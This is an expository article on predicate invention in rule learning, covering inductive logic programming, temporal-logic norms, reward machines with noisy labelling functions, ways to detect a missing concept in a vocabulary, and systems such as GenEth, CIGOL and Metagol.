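# Predicate invention: how rule learners add concepts missing from their vocabulary, and whether the results can be audited as norms

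## Rules, propositions and labelling functions

Predicate invention is the branch of rule learning in which a learner adds new concepts to the vocabulary its designer gave it. Some machine-learning systems produce rules that people can read, such as "do not vacuum a room while someone is asleep in it". Such a system can state rules only in the terms it has, so if it has no term for "asleep", and no other terms from which to build one, it cannot state that rule however many examples it is given. Researchers have worked on predicate invention since the late 1980s, first in logic programming and later in robotics and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Invented terms pose a particular problem when the rules are norms, meaning rules about what is forbidden, required or permitted, because people may want to inspect a norm before a machine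 acts on it, and a term the machine invented has no agreed meaning.

### Predicates, facts and rules

A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation that is true or false of given objects. The predicate `parent(X,Y)` is true of two people when the first is a parent of the second. The capital letters are variables. Replacing variables with names gives a statement such as `enjoys_lego(alice)`, which is called a fact if the system takes it as true. A proposition, such as "door open", has no variables and is true or false of a whole situation. A learner's vocabulary is the set of predicates and propositions it may use in its rules.

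A rule has a head and a body. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, use this one:

```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The head, on the left, is true whenever every statement in the body is true. The comma means "and".

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the field that learns such rules from examples. An ILP task has three inputs: background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. In the lego case, B contains the facts that Alice and Bob are lego builders, that Claire and Dave are estate agents, and that Alice and Claire enjoy lego. The one positive example is `happy(alice)`, and the negative examples are the same statement about the other three. The learner searches for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, that meets two conditions:

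- H is complete: together with B it entails every example in E⁺.
- H is consistent: together with B it entails no example in E⁻.

Rules and facts entail an example if it is true in every situation in which they are true. The rule "lego builders are happy" fails because it entails that Bob is happy, and "people who enjoy lego are happy" fails because it entails that Claire is. The two-part rule above passes. Real examples often contain mistakes, so most systems instead look for a hypothesis that entails as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

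Removing `enjoys_lego` from the background knowledge leaves Alice and Bob with exactly the same facts, so no rule can separate them without naming Alice. The problem is a missing predicate, rather than a fault in the data or the search.

Nothing in B states that Bob dislikes lego. ILP usually adopts the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the system cannot derive as false. This is harmless for a family tree but less safe for a robot. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns against confusing the assumption with incomplete perception. A robot that has not looked at the table has no fact about a book being on it, so under the assumption it would conclude that the book is not there.

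### Norms in temporal logic

Many norms concern what happens over time. They are often written in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Its formulas apply to a run, a sequence of states, each with the set of propositions true in it. The formula G p ("always p") holds if p is true now and in every later state, and F p ("eventually p") holds if p is true now or in some later state. Each can be defined using the other, since "always p" is the same as "not eventually not p".

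Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, invented a small privacy act to test this logic. The act forbids the collection of personal information without a court order, but it excuses an offender who destroys the information before accessing it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, express the excuse with a formula that, with words in place of their letters, reads:

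G ( (collected ∧ ¬authorised) → F destroyed )

At every moment, if the firm collects personal information without authorisation, then at that moment or later it destroys the information.

Governatori concluded that temporal logic may be unfit for norms. He argued that a norm differs from other constraints because someone can violate it without making the system inconsistent, and his translation of the act accepted as compliant a run that plainly broke one of its prohibitions. Alechina and colleagues replied that the fault lay in the translation, which had rendered "permitted" as "will eventually happen". Their formulas classify every run as fully compliant, compliant after compensation, or violating, and they classify that run correctly. Their reply seems correct, but a formula only determines which runs comply. Something else has to establish that the agent ought to comply and how serious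 a breach is. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, supply this by defining a norm as a formula paired with a numerical weight. Their simulated vacuum robot has the norm "always rooms clean" with weight 1, "always not damaged" with weight 200, and a norm against injuring humans with weight 40,000. When the robot cannot obey all its norms, it may temporarily suspend one and incur a penalty proportional to that norm's weight.

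The privacy formula also misses the act's requirement of destruction *before access*, because the original four-letter vocabulary has no proposition for access. Alechina and colleagues concede in a footnote that "not read until destroyed" would have been better, but writing that requires adding the proposition "read".

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a way to tell a reinforcement-learning agent about a task with several stages. Toro Icarte and co-workers proposed the idea in 2018, and the fuller treatment by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, defines it as a finite automaton. In its simple form it has these parts:

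- a finite set U of nodes, with a starting node u₀, and a set F of terminal nodes that end the task;
- a set P of propositions;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current node and the set of propositions true at this step and returns the next node;
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

(The original definition calls the nodes "states". "Node" keeps them apart from the states of the environment.)

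Their standard example is an office laid out as a grid. The agent must fetch coffee and bring it to the office without stepping on any decoration, so P contains *coffee*, *office* and *decoration*. From u₀ the machine moves to u₁ when *coffee* becomes true. From u₁ it moves to a terminal node when *office* becomes true, and pays a reward of 1. If *decoration* becomes true at either node, the task ends with no reward. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give a successful run of five labels, starting one cell to the right of the coffee machine:

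| Move | Cell reached | True propositions | Node afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4,6) | none | u₀ | 0 |
| left | (3,6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4,6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4,5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4,4) | office | terminal | 1 |

The agent is in cell (4,6) twice, and only the node records that it has the coffee the second time. Standard learning algorithms have difficulty with rewards that depend on history in this way, because they assume that the current state contains all the relevant information. The difficulty disappears once the agent treats the pair of state and node as its state. However, a machine with finitely many nodes cannot, for example, keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a place.

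Reward machines and temporal-logic norms are closely related. Software can translate several formal languages, including temporal logics, into reward machines, and Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly turn each norm into an automaton that runs alongside the environment. Reward machines and these automata both take as input the set of propositions that are true at each time step.

### The labelling function

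The labelling function produces that stream by mapping what happens in the environment to the propositions that are true there. Toro Icarte and colleagues write it as L: S × A × S → 2^P, where L takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns a subset of the propositions P. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) says this function grounds a reward machine, meaning that it ties the machine's symbols to the world. Without it, *coffee* would label a transition in the machine but would not refer to anything in the environment.

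Errors in L affect every learned rule. If the coffee detector fires in an empty corridor, the machine moves to u₁, and the agent can then collect the full reward by walking to the office with nothing in its hands, even though the machine itself is correct. Errors can also lead the learner to infer the wrong machine. If the detector misses the coffee in the run above, the learner sees a rewarded run in which *office* was the only proposition that was ever true. If it trusts the labels, it will infer a machine that gives the reward for reaching the office alone.

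Even an accurate detector can give a large share of false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. If an agent takes 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, it is at a coffee cell in 200 of them, and the sensor fires in 198 of those. In the other 10,600 steps, the sensor fires falsely 106 times. So when the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is 198/304, or about 65%. This probability falls as the event gets rarer, which is a problem for norms because many of them concern events that ought to be rare, such as injuries.

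The same team tested how label errors affect learning. ISA, an earlier learner built for error-free labels, solved the coffee task with perfect sensors but did substantially worse with noisy ones. Their system, Prob-IRM, treats each label as a probability, samples several possible histories from each run, and gives them to an ILP system as weighted examples that the system can leave unexplained for a penalty. This worked nearly as well as a handcrafted machine on most tasks. With sensors at 80% confidence, performance held up on tasks that required visiting up to three places in order, began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five, because the chance of an error-free successful run shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. In another test, the team replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, some of them poor. The agents with the learned and handcrafted machines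 both fell short of the best behaviour, so having the right rule did not make up for bad labels.

For years, work on learning reward machines set this problem aside. Parac and colleagues observe that most methods assume an oracle that detects every event perfectly. Toro Icarte and colleagues made the same point in the conclusion of the revised version of their paper, published in 2022. They wrote that all the learners assumed a correct labelling function, and that how to learn the function and the machine together remained unknown. The assumption has become harder to keep now that designers get labels from vision-language models, which are neural networks that answer questions about images. *RM-VLM* (2026) treats such labels as noisy and keeps a probability for each node, because tracking a single node as if the labels were certain can badly degrade the agent's behaviour. Its vocabulary still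 comes from a description of the task in ordinary language. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) takes up the more recent project of recovering both the labels and the machine from an agent's behaviour.

### Two ways to extend a vocabulary

The textbook example of predicate invention is a family tree. A learner has the predicates `mother` and `father` and must learn `grandparent`. With only those two it needs four rules, one for each combination (mother's mother, mother's father and so on). A learner that can invent predicates finds three shorter ones:

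```
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
```

A reader recognises `inv` as "parent", but that word is not in the learner's vocabulary. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that invented symbols come with placeholder names like `inv`.

Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, give a formal definition. Let ps(X) be the set of all predicate symbols that occur in X. A hypothesis H contains an invented predicate if and only if

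ps(H) \ ps(B ∪ E⁺ ∪ E⁻) ≠ ∅

Predicate invention occurs when at least one symbol in the hypothesis H appears in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. Invention is necessary if no solution exists without it, and useful if it yields a better-scoring solution. The definition concerns only symbols. It does not require that the new predicate match a concept any person has, or that it be true of the same cases as the word a reader would pick for it.

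In the family tree, `inv` is a *defined predicate*, a predicate whose meaning is given by rules over predicates the learner already had. Anyone who understands `mother` and `father` can work out when `inv` is true. Replacing `inv` with its definition wherever it occurs, which is called unfolding, gives back the four original rules. A defined predicate can make a rule shorter and easier to find, but it adds no information about the world. If the vocabulary has no predicate that bears on whether someone is asleep, combining the existing predicates will not produce one.

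For that, the learner needs a *perceptual predicate*. A learned classifier uses raw observations, such as camera images or joint positions, to decide whether the predicate is true. In a reward machine, this means adding a proposition to P and extending the labelling function to detect it. Cropper and Morel's definition fits this case only loosely. The symbol is new, but H contains no rules that define it, so it cannot be unfolded. Its meaning is encoded in the classifier's weights, so someone has to run the classifier on cases to find the predicate's extension, the set of cases in which it is true.

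*VisualPredicator* (2024), a system for robot planning, makes nearly the same division. Short programs evaluate its "primitive" predicates on the raw state with the help of a vision-language model, while its "derived" predicates depend only on the truth values of other predicates. The planner has to predict only how an action changes the primitive predicates, because the derived ones can then be calculated. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) instead separates predicates over the recorded features of objects from predicates over images, so its categories do not correspond exactly to the defined and the perceptual.

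The two kinds often occur in one rule set, with defined predicates built from perceptual ones. *VisualPredicator* notes that no vision-language model is fully accurate, even on simple questions such as whether the robot is holding a jug. A derived predicate that uses the model's answer can therefore be correctly defined and still misdescribe the scene.

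## How to tell that a vocabulary lacks a concept

A learner whose vocabulary lacks a concept usually returns the best rule it can build from the predicates it has, rather than stopping with an error, and that rule may look sensible. To notice the gap, one has to know what the learner can express and then look for cases it cannot tell apart.

### The vocabularies of two norm learners

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn the norms of a small community by observing it. The agents live on a grid with apple orchards and a river. Apples give reward, but they grow back more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Norms take one of two forms:

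- A prohibition is a pair ⟨Prohib, Post⟩. Prohib is a set of actions and Post describes an effect. An agent violates the prohibition if it takes one of the actions and Post is true in the resulting state. For example, an agent may not move to a cell that has apples and lies in foreign territory.
- An obligation is a triple ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩. Once Pre becomes true, the agent has τ steps to make Post true. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps.

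A program generates the candidates by combining a few predicates with numerical thresholds, producing 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Each starts with a probability of 0.05. When another agent acts, the learner calculates how likely that action would be if a given candidate were the only norm in force, and updates the candidate's probability by Bayes' rule. It adopts a norm once its probability reaches 0.95.

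In one test, the learner observed three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had adopted on average 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of its adopted norms were in force. Some of the extra norms were near-duplicates with a different threshold. Others were false, such as "do not move when the river is more than 55% dirty". No agent followed that norm, but the river never got that dirty because agents kept cleaning it.

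The candidates mention apples, property, dirt, the direction an agent faces, its role, the time since it last paid someone, and whether another agent broke a norm. Suppose the community also had the norm "do not take an apple that another agent is already walking towards". The simulator tracks every agent's position, but no predicate in the candidates relates an apple to another agent's path, so the learner cannot express this norm. It also cannot express "do not enter someone else's property while the river is dirty", because the generator never combines those two conditions, although both are in the vocabulary. A longer list of candidates would fix the second problem but not the first.

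Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search the much larger space of temporal-logic formulas. The designer supplies the propositions and the labelling function, and the method looks for short formulas that fit the demonstrator's behaviour better than they fit random behaviour. It measures fit by violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one must delete from a run for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less.

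The main test uses a simulated vacuum robot. The propositions are *roomClean*, *batteryDead* and one for each action, which is true if that was the robot's last action. In all 20 runs, the method found the formula "always *roomClean*". The demonstrator had followed a more complicated formula, but both lead to the same behaviour.

The demonstration also contains a pattern that this vocabulary describes badly. The robot starts with three units of battery, vacuums twice, docks when it has one unit left, recharges and starts again. A person would say that it docks when the battery is low, but the vocabulary has no proposition for a low battery. *Vacuum* is the only true proposition both with two units left, when the robot vacuums again, and with one unit left, when it docks. The temporal formula "dock after vacuuming twice in a row" fits the whole demonstration but would be wrong for a robot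 with a bigger battery.

Neither system has a way to add the missing term. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a future learner could ask for demonstrations in new environments, though still "involving the same predicates". Their later method, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, learns only the weights of norms the designer has already written.

### Identical cases with opposite verdicts

The clearest sign of a missing concept is a pair of cases that have the same description but different right answers. A constructed example shows how to count such cases.

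A hospital robot delivers supplies to patients' rooms. Its vocabulary consists of *patient present*, *daytime* and *delivery due*. In a log of 40 separate visits, all three propositions are true every time, and staff objected to 10 visits. A rule over this vocabulary can depend only on whether these propositions are true, so it must give the same verdict on all 40 visits. The rule "entering is allowed" is wrong on 10 visits and "entering is forbidden" is wrong on 30, so no rule over this vocabulary makes fewer than 10 errors.

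The same count works for any log. Group the cases by label, and for each label ℓ let a(ℓ) be the number of cases with an objection and b(ℓ) the number without. Every rule over the vocabulary makes at least this many errors:

Σ min( a(ℓ), b(ℓ) ), summed over all labels ℓ

A better learning algorithm cannot get below this floor, and neither can a longer search.

Adding the proposition *curtain closed*, which is true in exactly the 10 visits that drew objections, splits the visits into a group of 10 with only objections and a group of 30 with none. The floor drops to zero, and the rule "do not enter while the curtain is closed" reaches it. A rule with any other proposition that was true in exactly those 10 visits would also reach it.

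Removing the errors is weak evidence that the new proposition is right, because a learner could write "true" beside the 10 visits and "false" beside the rest. That would fit perfectly but give no answer for visit 41. The evidence would be much stronger if the ward already had a curtain sensor and its old records matched the objections. An unrelated sensor that fired on 10 of the 40 visits at random would have about a 1 in 850 million chance of matching, because there are about 850 million ways to choose 10 visits from 40. Trying thousands of sensors until one matched would weaken that evidence.

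The count also assumes that each visit is independent of the others. If the 40 visits were one long run and staff objected to every fourth, the visits would have identical labels but different histories. A reward machine that counts to four could express the rule without any new proposition. For norms that involve time, one should therefore compare whole histories of labels before any preprocessing. Prob-IRM, the learner that Parac and colleagues designed for noisy labels, first deletes empty labels and then merges identical adjacent labels, so four identical visits in a row look the same as one.

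A floor of zero does not show that the vocabulary is adequate. Twenty propositions allow more than a million labels, so most of the 40 visits could have a label of their own. A rule that lists the 10 offending labels would then fit the log but be useless for new visits. In such a log, the main symptom of a missing concept is a high error rate on new visits, which can have many other causes.

Chance can also give identical cases different outcomes. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a tiny environment with a single proposition, *good*, and an action, *try*, that makes it true 1% of the time. The demonstrator tries at every step and nearly always fails. 18 of 20 runs returned "always false", a formula that nothing can satisfy, when the method scored only the states the demonstrator reached, but all 20 returned "always *good*" when it scored the demonstrator's choice of actions. The vocabulary was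 adequate, and the demonstrator failed because of bad luck. The count above should therefore use people's verdicts or choices, not results that depend on chance.

The same kind of clash can make it impossible to learn a reward machine. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, give an example that sets the coffee task on a grid with two rows and five columns, with obstacles in place of decorations. The agent's detectors make mistakes, so in one successful run the observed labels differ from the true ones:

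| Cell (row, column) | True propositions | Observed propositions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | none | none | 0 |
| (1,2) | coffee | coffee, obstacle | 0 |
| (1,3) | none | none | 0 |
| (1,4) | none | office | 0 |
| (2,4) | office | office | 1 |

Given the observed labels, the correct machine moves to its failure node in the second cell and never outputs the reward. Verginis and colleagues conclude that no other machine would work, because the observed labels are ambiguous about where the office is. Suppose that on the last step of a second run, the agent walks into the outer wall and stays in cell (1,4). The observed labels are the same as in the table, but the reward is 0. A reward machine always outputs the same rewards for the same sequence of labels, so it must get one of the two runs wrong.

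The algorithm of Verginis and colleagues looks for the smallest machine that fits all the runs that earlier machines got wrong. It uses a logic solver to search for a machine with one node, then two, then three. If no machine fits, the search doesn't stop on its own. They warn that it can produce arbitrarily large machines and take very long to run, and they recommend limiting the number of nodes. A machine that keeps growing as data comes in may mean that a concept is missing, though a complicated task would have the same effect. Checking first for runs with equal labels and unequal rewards takes much less computation, and finding any proves that no machine fits.

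### Missing concept or faulty detector

The office example has a clash but no missing concept. The task needs only *coffee*, *office* and *obstacle*, and the detectors are at fault. In Verginis and colleagues' method, the agent keeps a probability for each proposition in each cell and updates it with every new reading. When these estimates have changed enough, the agent discards its machine and learns a new one. They prove that the agent ends up with a machine equivalent to the true one if its estimates eventually become more likely right than wrong and its episodes are long enough.

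*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Prob-IRM, describes each sensor by two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability that the sensor fires when its proposition is true, and specificity is the probability that it does not fire when the proposition is false. Bayes' rule combines these with the proposition's prior probability, as in the calculation that gave 65% for the coffee sensor.

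This calculation works only for propositions already in the vocabulary. *Curtain closed* has no sensor and no prior, so the method cannot assign it a probability. Both versions of the work assume that no concept is missing. The 2024 paper requires the labels to represent the history faithfully, and the 2026 paper requires them to preserve enough information to determine the reward and the end of the episode.

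If that assumption is false, a learner that tolerates noise may hide the problem. Prob-IRM's rule learner minimises the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they leave unexplained. Parac and colleagues describe a task with two examples, each with a penalty of 1. A rule that explains both has length 2, while an empty set of rules leaves one example unexplained, for a total of 1, so the learner returns the empty set. In the hospital, such a learner could treat the 10 objections as noise and conclude that entering is allowed. Anyone who uses such a learner should check whether the examples it left unexplained have the same labels as examples with the opposite verdict.

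Repeated measurement can often distinguish a missing concept from a noisy detector. Suppose the robot has the proposition *curtain closed*, with a detector that is right 90% of the time. Over the 40 visits, it would on average miss one of the 10 closed curtains and report 3 of the 30 open ones as closed, for a total of 4 errors. If the robot took three independent readings per visit and used the majority result, the detector would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, or about once in 40 visits. If the robot lacks the proposition, three readings of *patient present* are no better than one. The 10 errors would remain, and a log ten times as long would have about 100.

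This test fails if the detector's errors are not independent. Suppose the vocabulary contains *patient asleep*, the detector reported it as false on all 40 visits, and staff objected to 10 of them because the patient was asleep. If the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and its errors are independent, the probability that it would miss all 10 sleeping patients is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. But if the camera cannot capture a sleeping patient in a darkened room, the detector will miss all 10, and the log will be the same as if the vocabulary lacked the concept. The labels cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to check the recordings to determine whether to improve the detector or add a new proposition.

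### What defined predicates can and cannot fix

Defining new predicates from the old ones never lowers the minimum number of errors. Suppose visits 3 and 17 have the same label. A defined proposition gets its value from the label, so it has the same value in both visits. The same is true of any proposition defined from that one, through any number of layers.

The same holds for predicates with objects, as in the lego example without `enjoys_lego`, provided that exchanging the two names throughout the background knowledge leaves it unchanged. That condition is strict, however. Two patients may have all the same properties and still differ because one shares a room with someone infectious. This definition picks that patient out:

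```
exposed(X) :- shares_room(X,Y), infectious(Y).
```

In that case the old vocabulary already distinguished the two patients, and the definition only makes the difference easier to use.

This affects how to read Cropper and Morel's distinction between necessary and useful invention. Both notions are relative to a hypothesis space, the rule sets that the learner may consider. In the family-tree example, defining `grandparent` without invention takes four rules containing 12 literals (a literal here is a predicate with its arguments), while defining it with the invented `inv` takes three rules containing 7. Invention is useful here because Cropper and Morel prefer rule sets with fewer literals. It is also necessary in their experiments, which allow at most three rules, but with a limit of four it would be merely useful. So invention can be "necessary" in their sense just because the rule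 limit is too low, which does not show that the vocabulary lacks information about the world.

An invented predicate can do more when its definition refers to itself. For example, two rules define `ancestor`: a parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. These two rules replace an infinite list of separate rules for parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and so on.

Logicians have a general theorem about such savings. Zach's *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols* explains it with Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its induction principle is a template for infinitely many axioms, and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved that no finite set of axioms in the same vocabulary has the same consequences. In 1952 Stephen Kleene proved that, if new predicates may be added, a finite set exists for any theory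 whose theorems a computer program could list. If the theory's language includes identity ("equals"), the theory must also be true only in infinite domains. William Craig and Robert Vaught strengthened the result in 1958.

The proof uses the new predicates to describe enough arithmetic to represent sentences as numbers. One predicate applies to the numbers of the theory's own sentences, and another applies to the numbers of true sentences. A single axiom stating that all the theory's axioms are true then replaces the infinite list.

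In *Predicate Invention in ILP*, Stahl (1993) applied Kleene's theorem to rule learning. A learner has to output a finite hypothesis, and the theorem guarantees that one exists if the learner may use all of first-order logic and invents the right predicates. This guarantee is of limited practical help because Kleene's construction adds predicates whether or not the theory needs them, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a new predicate is needed. Most ILP systems also use much more restricted languages, and Stahl proved in *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming* that for some of these, inventing predicates does not help when learning fails.

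Kleene's theorem also does not help the hospital robot. It gives a finite way to state a theory that already exists in the old vocabulary, but the rule about curtains cannot be expressed in that vocabulary at all.

### Asking people for the missing feature

The information has to come from outside the vocabulary, for example from the people who gave the verdicts. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns ethical principles in dialogue with ethicists. Its main example is a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. An ethicist enters a case, says which of the two actions is better, and lists the ethically relevant features of each action, with a whole number for the degree to which each feature is present or absent. Each feature creates a duty to maximise or minimise it. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's, and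 an ILP algorithm finds thresholds on these differences that fit all the cases.

In the first case the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver in control. In the second the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. The program learns from these two cases that one action is preferable to another if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane, or if it scores at most 1 lower on staying in lane and at most 1 lower on respect for the driver's autonomy.

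GenEth treats two cases with the same features to the same degrees as ethically identical, so an action cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. The program can automatically detect when two verdicts contradict each other in this way. Anderson and Anderson argue that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way that the representation leaves out. Either a feature is missing, or an existing feature needs a wider range of degrees. The program does not work out which, so the ethicist has to find the difference and score it. A real car would then need a detector for it.

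Both verdicts must also be correct. People make mistakes and disagree, and adding a feature to explain a careless verdict makes the principle worse. In the hospital, it would be sensible to have a second member of staff review some of the 40 visits before adding anything to the vocabulary.

In the paper's step-by-step run, the ethicist supplies new features and wider ranges along with the cases, so no contradiction occurs. But with fewer features and narrower ranges, two of the driving cases would contradict each other. In one, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. In the other, the driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. If the only features were autonomy and keeping to the speed limit, each scored as 1 or −1, the two cases would be identical. Anderson and Anderson's representation separates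 them both by a feature for preventing imminent harm to people and by a score of −2 for extreme speeding.

Either change alone would remove the contradiction, but they lead to different decisions about a driver speeding far above the limit on the way to hospital. If the ethicist had only widened the range for speed, this driver would match the second case and the car would take over. If the ethicist had only added the feature for harm, the driver would match the first case and keep control.

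## Building new predicates from old ones in inductive logic programming

GenEth relies on an ethicist to supply a feature that its vocabulary lacks. When the vocabulary already distinguishes the cases, a program can define the new predicate itself from the predicates it has. ILP researchers have worked on ways to do this since the 1980s. There are too many possible definitions to try them all, and the methods differ mainly in how they limit the search.

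### What a new predicate saves

In the family example, an invented predicate for "parent" cuts the definition of `grandparent` from 12 literals to 7. The saving grows quickly with each generation. From `mother` and `father` alone, `great_grandparent` needs eight rules, one for each possible sequence of mothers and fathers. Each rule has four literals, which makes 32. With an invented predicate, eight literals are enough:

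```
great_grandparent(A,D) :- inv(A,B), inv(B,C), inv(C,D).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

A relation that spans n generations takes (n+1)·2ⁿ literals to define without the invented predicate and n+5 with it. For n = 1, the invented predicate increases the count from 4 to 6, because the target is "parent" itself and the invented predicate duplicates it.

Length matters because many ILP systems try short programs before long ones. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Learning Large Logic Programs By Going Beyond Entailment*, report that Metagol, one of the best-known systems with predicate invention, struggles to learn programs of more than about 8 rules or 24 literals. The long definition of `great_grandparent` is above that size, while the short one is well below it.

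### Why the search is hard

Stefan Kramer explained in 1995 why predicate invention is difficult, and Cropper and Dumančić reduce his explanation to three questions: when to invent a symbol, how to construct it, and how to judge whether to keep it.

Even constructing a new predicate requires the learner to choose the number, types and order of its arguments. In the family example, `inv` could have one argument ("is a parent"), two, or more. Each argument here has the type "person", but in other tasks it might be a list or a number. `inv(A,B)` could mean "A is a parent of B" or "A is a child of B", and either leads to a correct definition of `grandparent` if the learner uses the same argument order throughout. A learner that does not recognise the two versions as equivalent has to test both.

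Cropper, Morel and Muggleton (2019), in *Learning higher-order logic programs*, give a formula that shows what an extra symbol costs. It applies to learners that build every rule from a fixed set of templates. With m templates, at most j literals in a rule's body, and p predicate symbols, the number of programs with n rules is at most

(m · p^(j+1))ⁿ

Suppose a learner has two templates, one with a single body literal and one with two, and the symbols `mother`, `father` and `grandparent`. It can write at most 54 rules, and so at most about 157,000 programs of three rules. Adding a new symbol, `inv`, raises these limits to 128 rules and about 2.1 million programs, 13 times as many. If `inv` turns out to be useless, the extra search is wasted. But defining `grandparent` takes four rules without `inv` and only three with it. There are up to 8.5 million four-rule programs without `inv`, so adding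 it cuts the search to about a quarter.

### Inverse resolution

*Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) introduced the first method. Resolution is a logical deduction step that combines two rules. If one rule has `inv(A,B)` in its body and another makes `inv(A,B)` true whenever `father(A,B)` is, resolution produces a rule with `father(A,B)` in place of `inv(A,B)`. Inverse resolution starts from rules that could have resulted from such steps and looks for shorter or more general rules that would produce them.

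Two of the rules for `grandparent` show how this creates a symbol:

```
grandparent(A,C) :- mother(A,B), mother(B,C).
grandparent(A,C) :- father(A,B), mother(B,C).
```

They differ only in the first condition. The learner keeps what they share and gives the difference a new name:

```
grandparent(A,C) :- inv(A,B), mother(B,C).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

This step alone lengthens the full program from 12 literals to 13. Using `inv` in the other two rules shortens it to 10, and replacing the second condition in the same way shortens it to 7. A learner that accepted only steps that shorten the program would therefore never take the first one.

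Muggleton and Buntine's program, CIGOL ("logic" backwards), took an incomplete set of rules and examples of a high-level predicate and produced related sub-concepts, favouring simple ones. It tested generalisations by questioning a human teacher and asked the teacher to name each new concept, so a person looked at every invented predicate when it was created. The later systems in this section skip that step and produce names like `inv1`.

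The method's weakness is that almost any set of rules can be factored in many ways. Cropper and Dumančić note that nobody showed inverse resolution to be complete, meaning guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists. They attribute this partly to the lack of an explicit limit on which programs the learner may consider.

### Placeholders

The simplest limit is for the user to declare the new predicate in advance. In a system that accepts such placeholders, this line says that the learner may write rules for a relation `inv` between two people:

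```
modeh(1, inv(person,person)).
```

The learner then has to find only the definition, because the user has already decided that a predicate is missing and specified the number, types and order of its arguments. Cropper and Dumančić remark that this rather defeats the point of invention. Someone who knows that the vocabulary lacks a relation between two people may well know that the missing relation is "parent".

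The alternative is to generate every possible declaration automatically. With five types and up to three arguments, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 declarations for a single new symbol, each with its own set of possible definitions. Some systems also list all candidate rules before they start. Cerna and Cropper (2024) point out in *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention* that ILASP, which needs the user to name the invented symbols, would have to list about ten billion rules for one of their tasks.

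### Metarules

Metagol limits the form of rules instead. The user supplies metarules, which are templates with variables in place of predicate symbols. The most common is the chain metarule:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

Metagol learns by trying to prove the positive examples. Whenever it needs a rule that it does not have, it fills in a template. Cropper and Dumančić demonstrate this with a task about lists. The background knowledge has `head`, which gives the first item of a list, and `tail`, which gives the list without its first item. The only example is `f([i,l,p],p)`, and the only metarule is the chain. Reaching the third letter takes three steps (`tail`, `tail`, `head`), but the chain has room for two. Metagol proceeds as follows:

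1. It matches the example with the head of the chain, so P becomes `f`. It now has to prove `Q([i,l,p],C)` and `R(C,p)`.
2. No choice of `head` and `tail` for Q and R completes the proof, so Metagol substitutes a new symbol, `f_1`, for Q.
3. To prove `f_1([i,l,p],C)`, it uses the chain again with `f_1` as P. Substituting `tail` for both Q and R works, and C becomes the list `[p]`.
4. It has `R([p],p)` left to prove, and substituting `head` for R does so.

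The substitution that creates the new symbol is {P = `f`, Q = `f_1`, R = `head`}. With words in place of the variables' letters, the finished program is:

```
f(List,Item) :- f_1(List,Rest), head(Rest,Item).
f_1(List,Rest) :- tail(List,Middle), tail(Middle,Rest).
```

Here `f_1` means "remove the first two items". The template determines the number and order of the symbol's arguments. Metagol invents a symbol only after its search for a smaller program fails. It first looks for a solution with one rule and no new symbols, then with two rules and one new symbol, then with three rules and two new symbols, and so on. This order guarantees that the solution it returns has the fewest rules the metarules allow.

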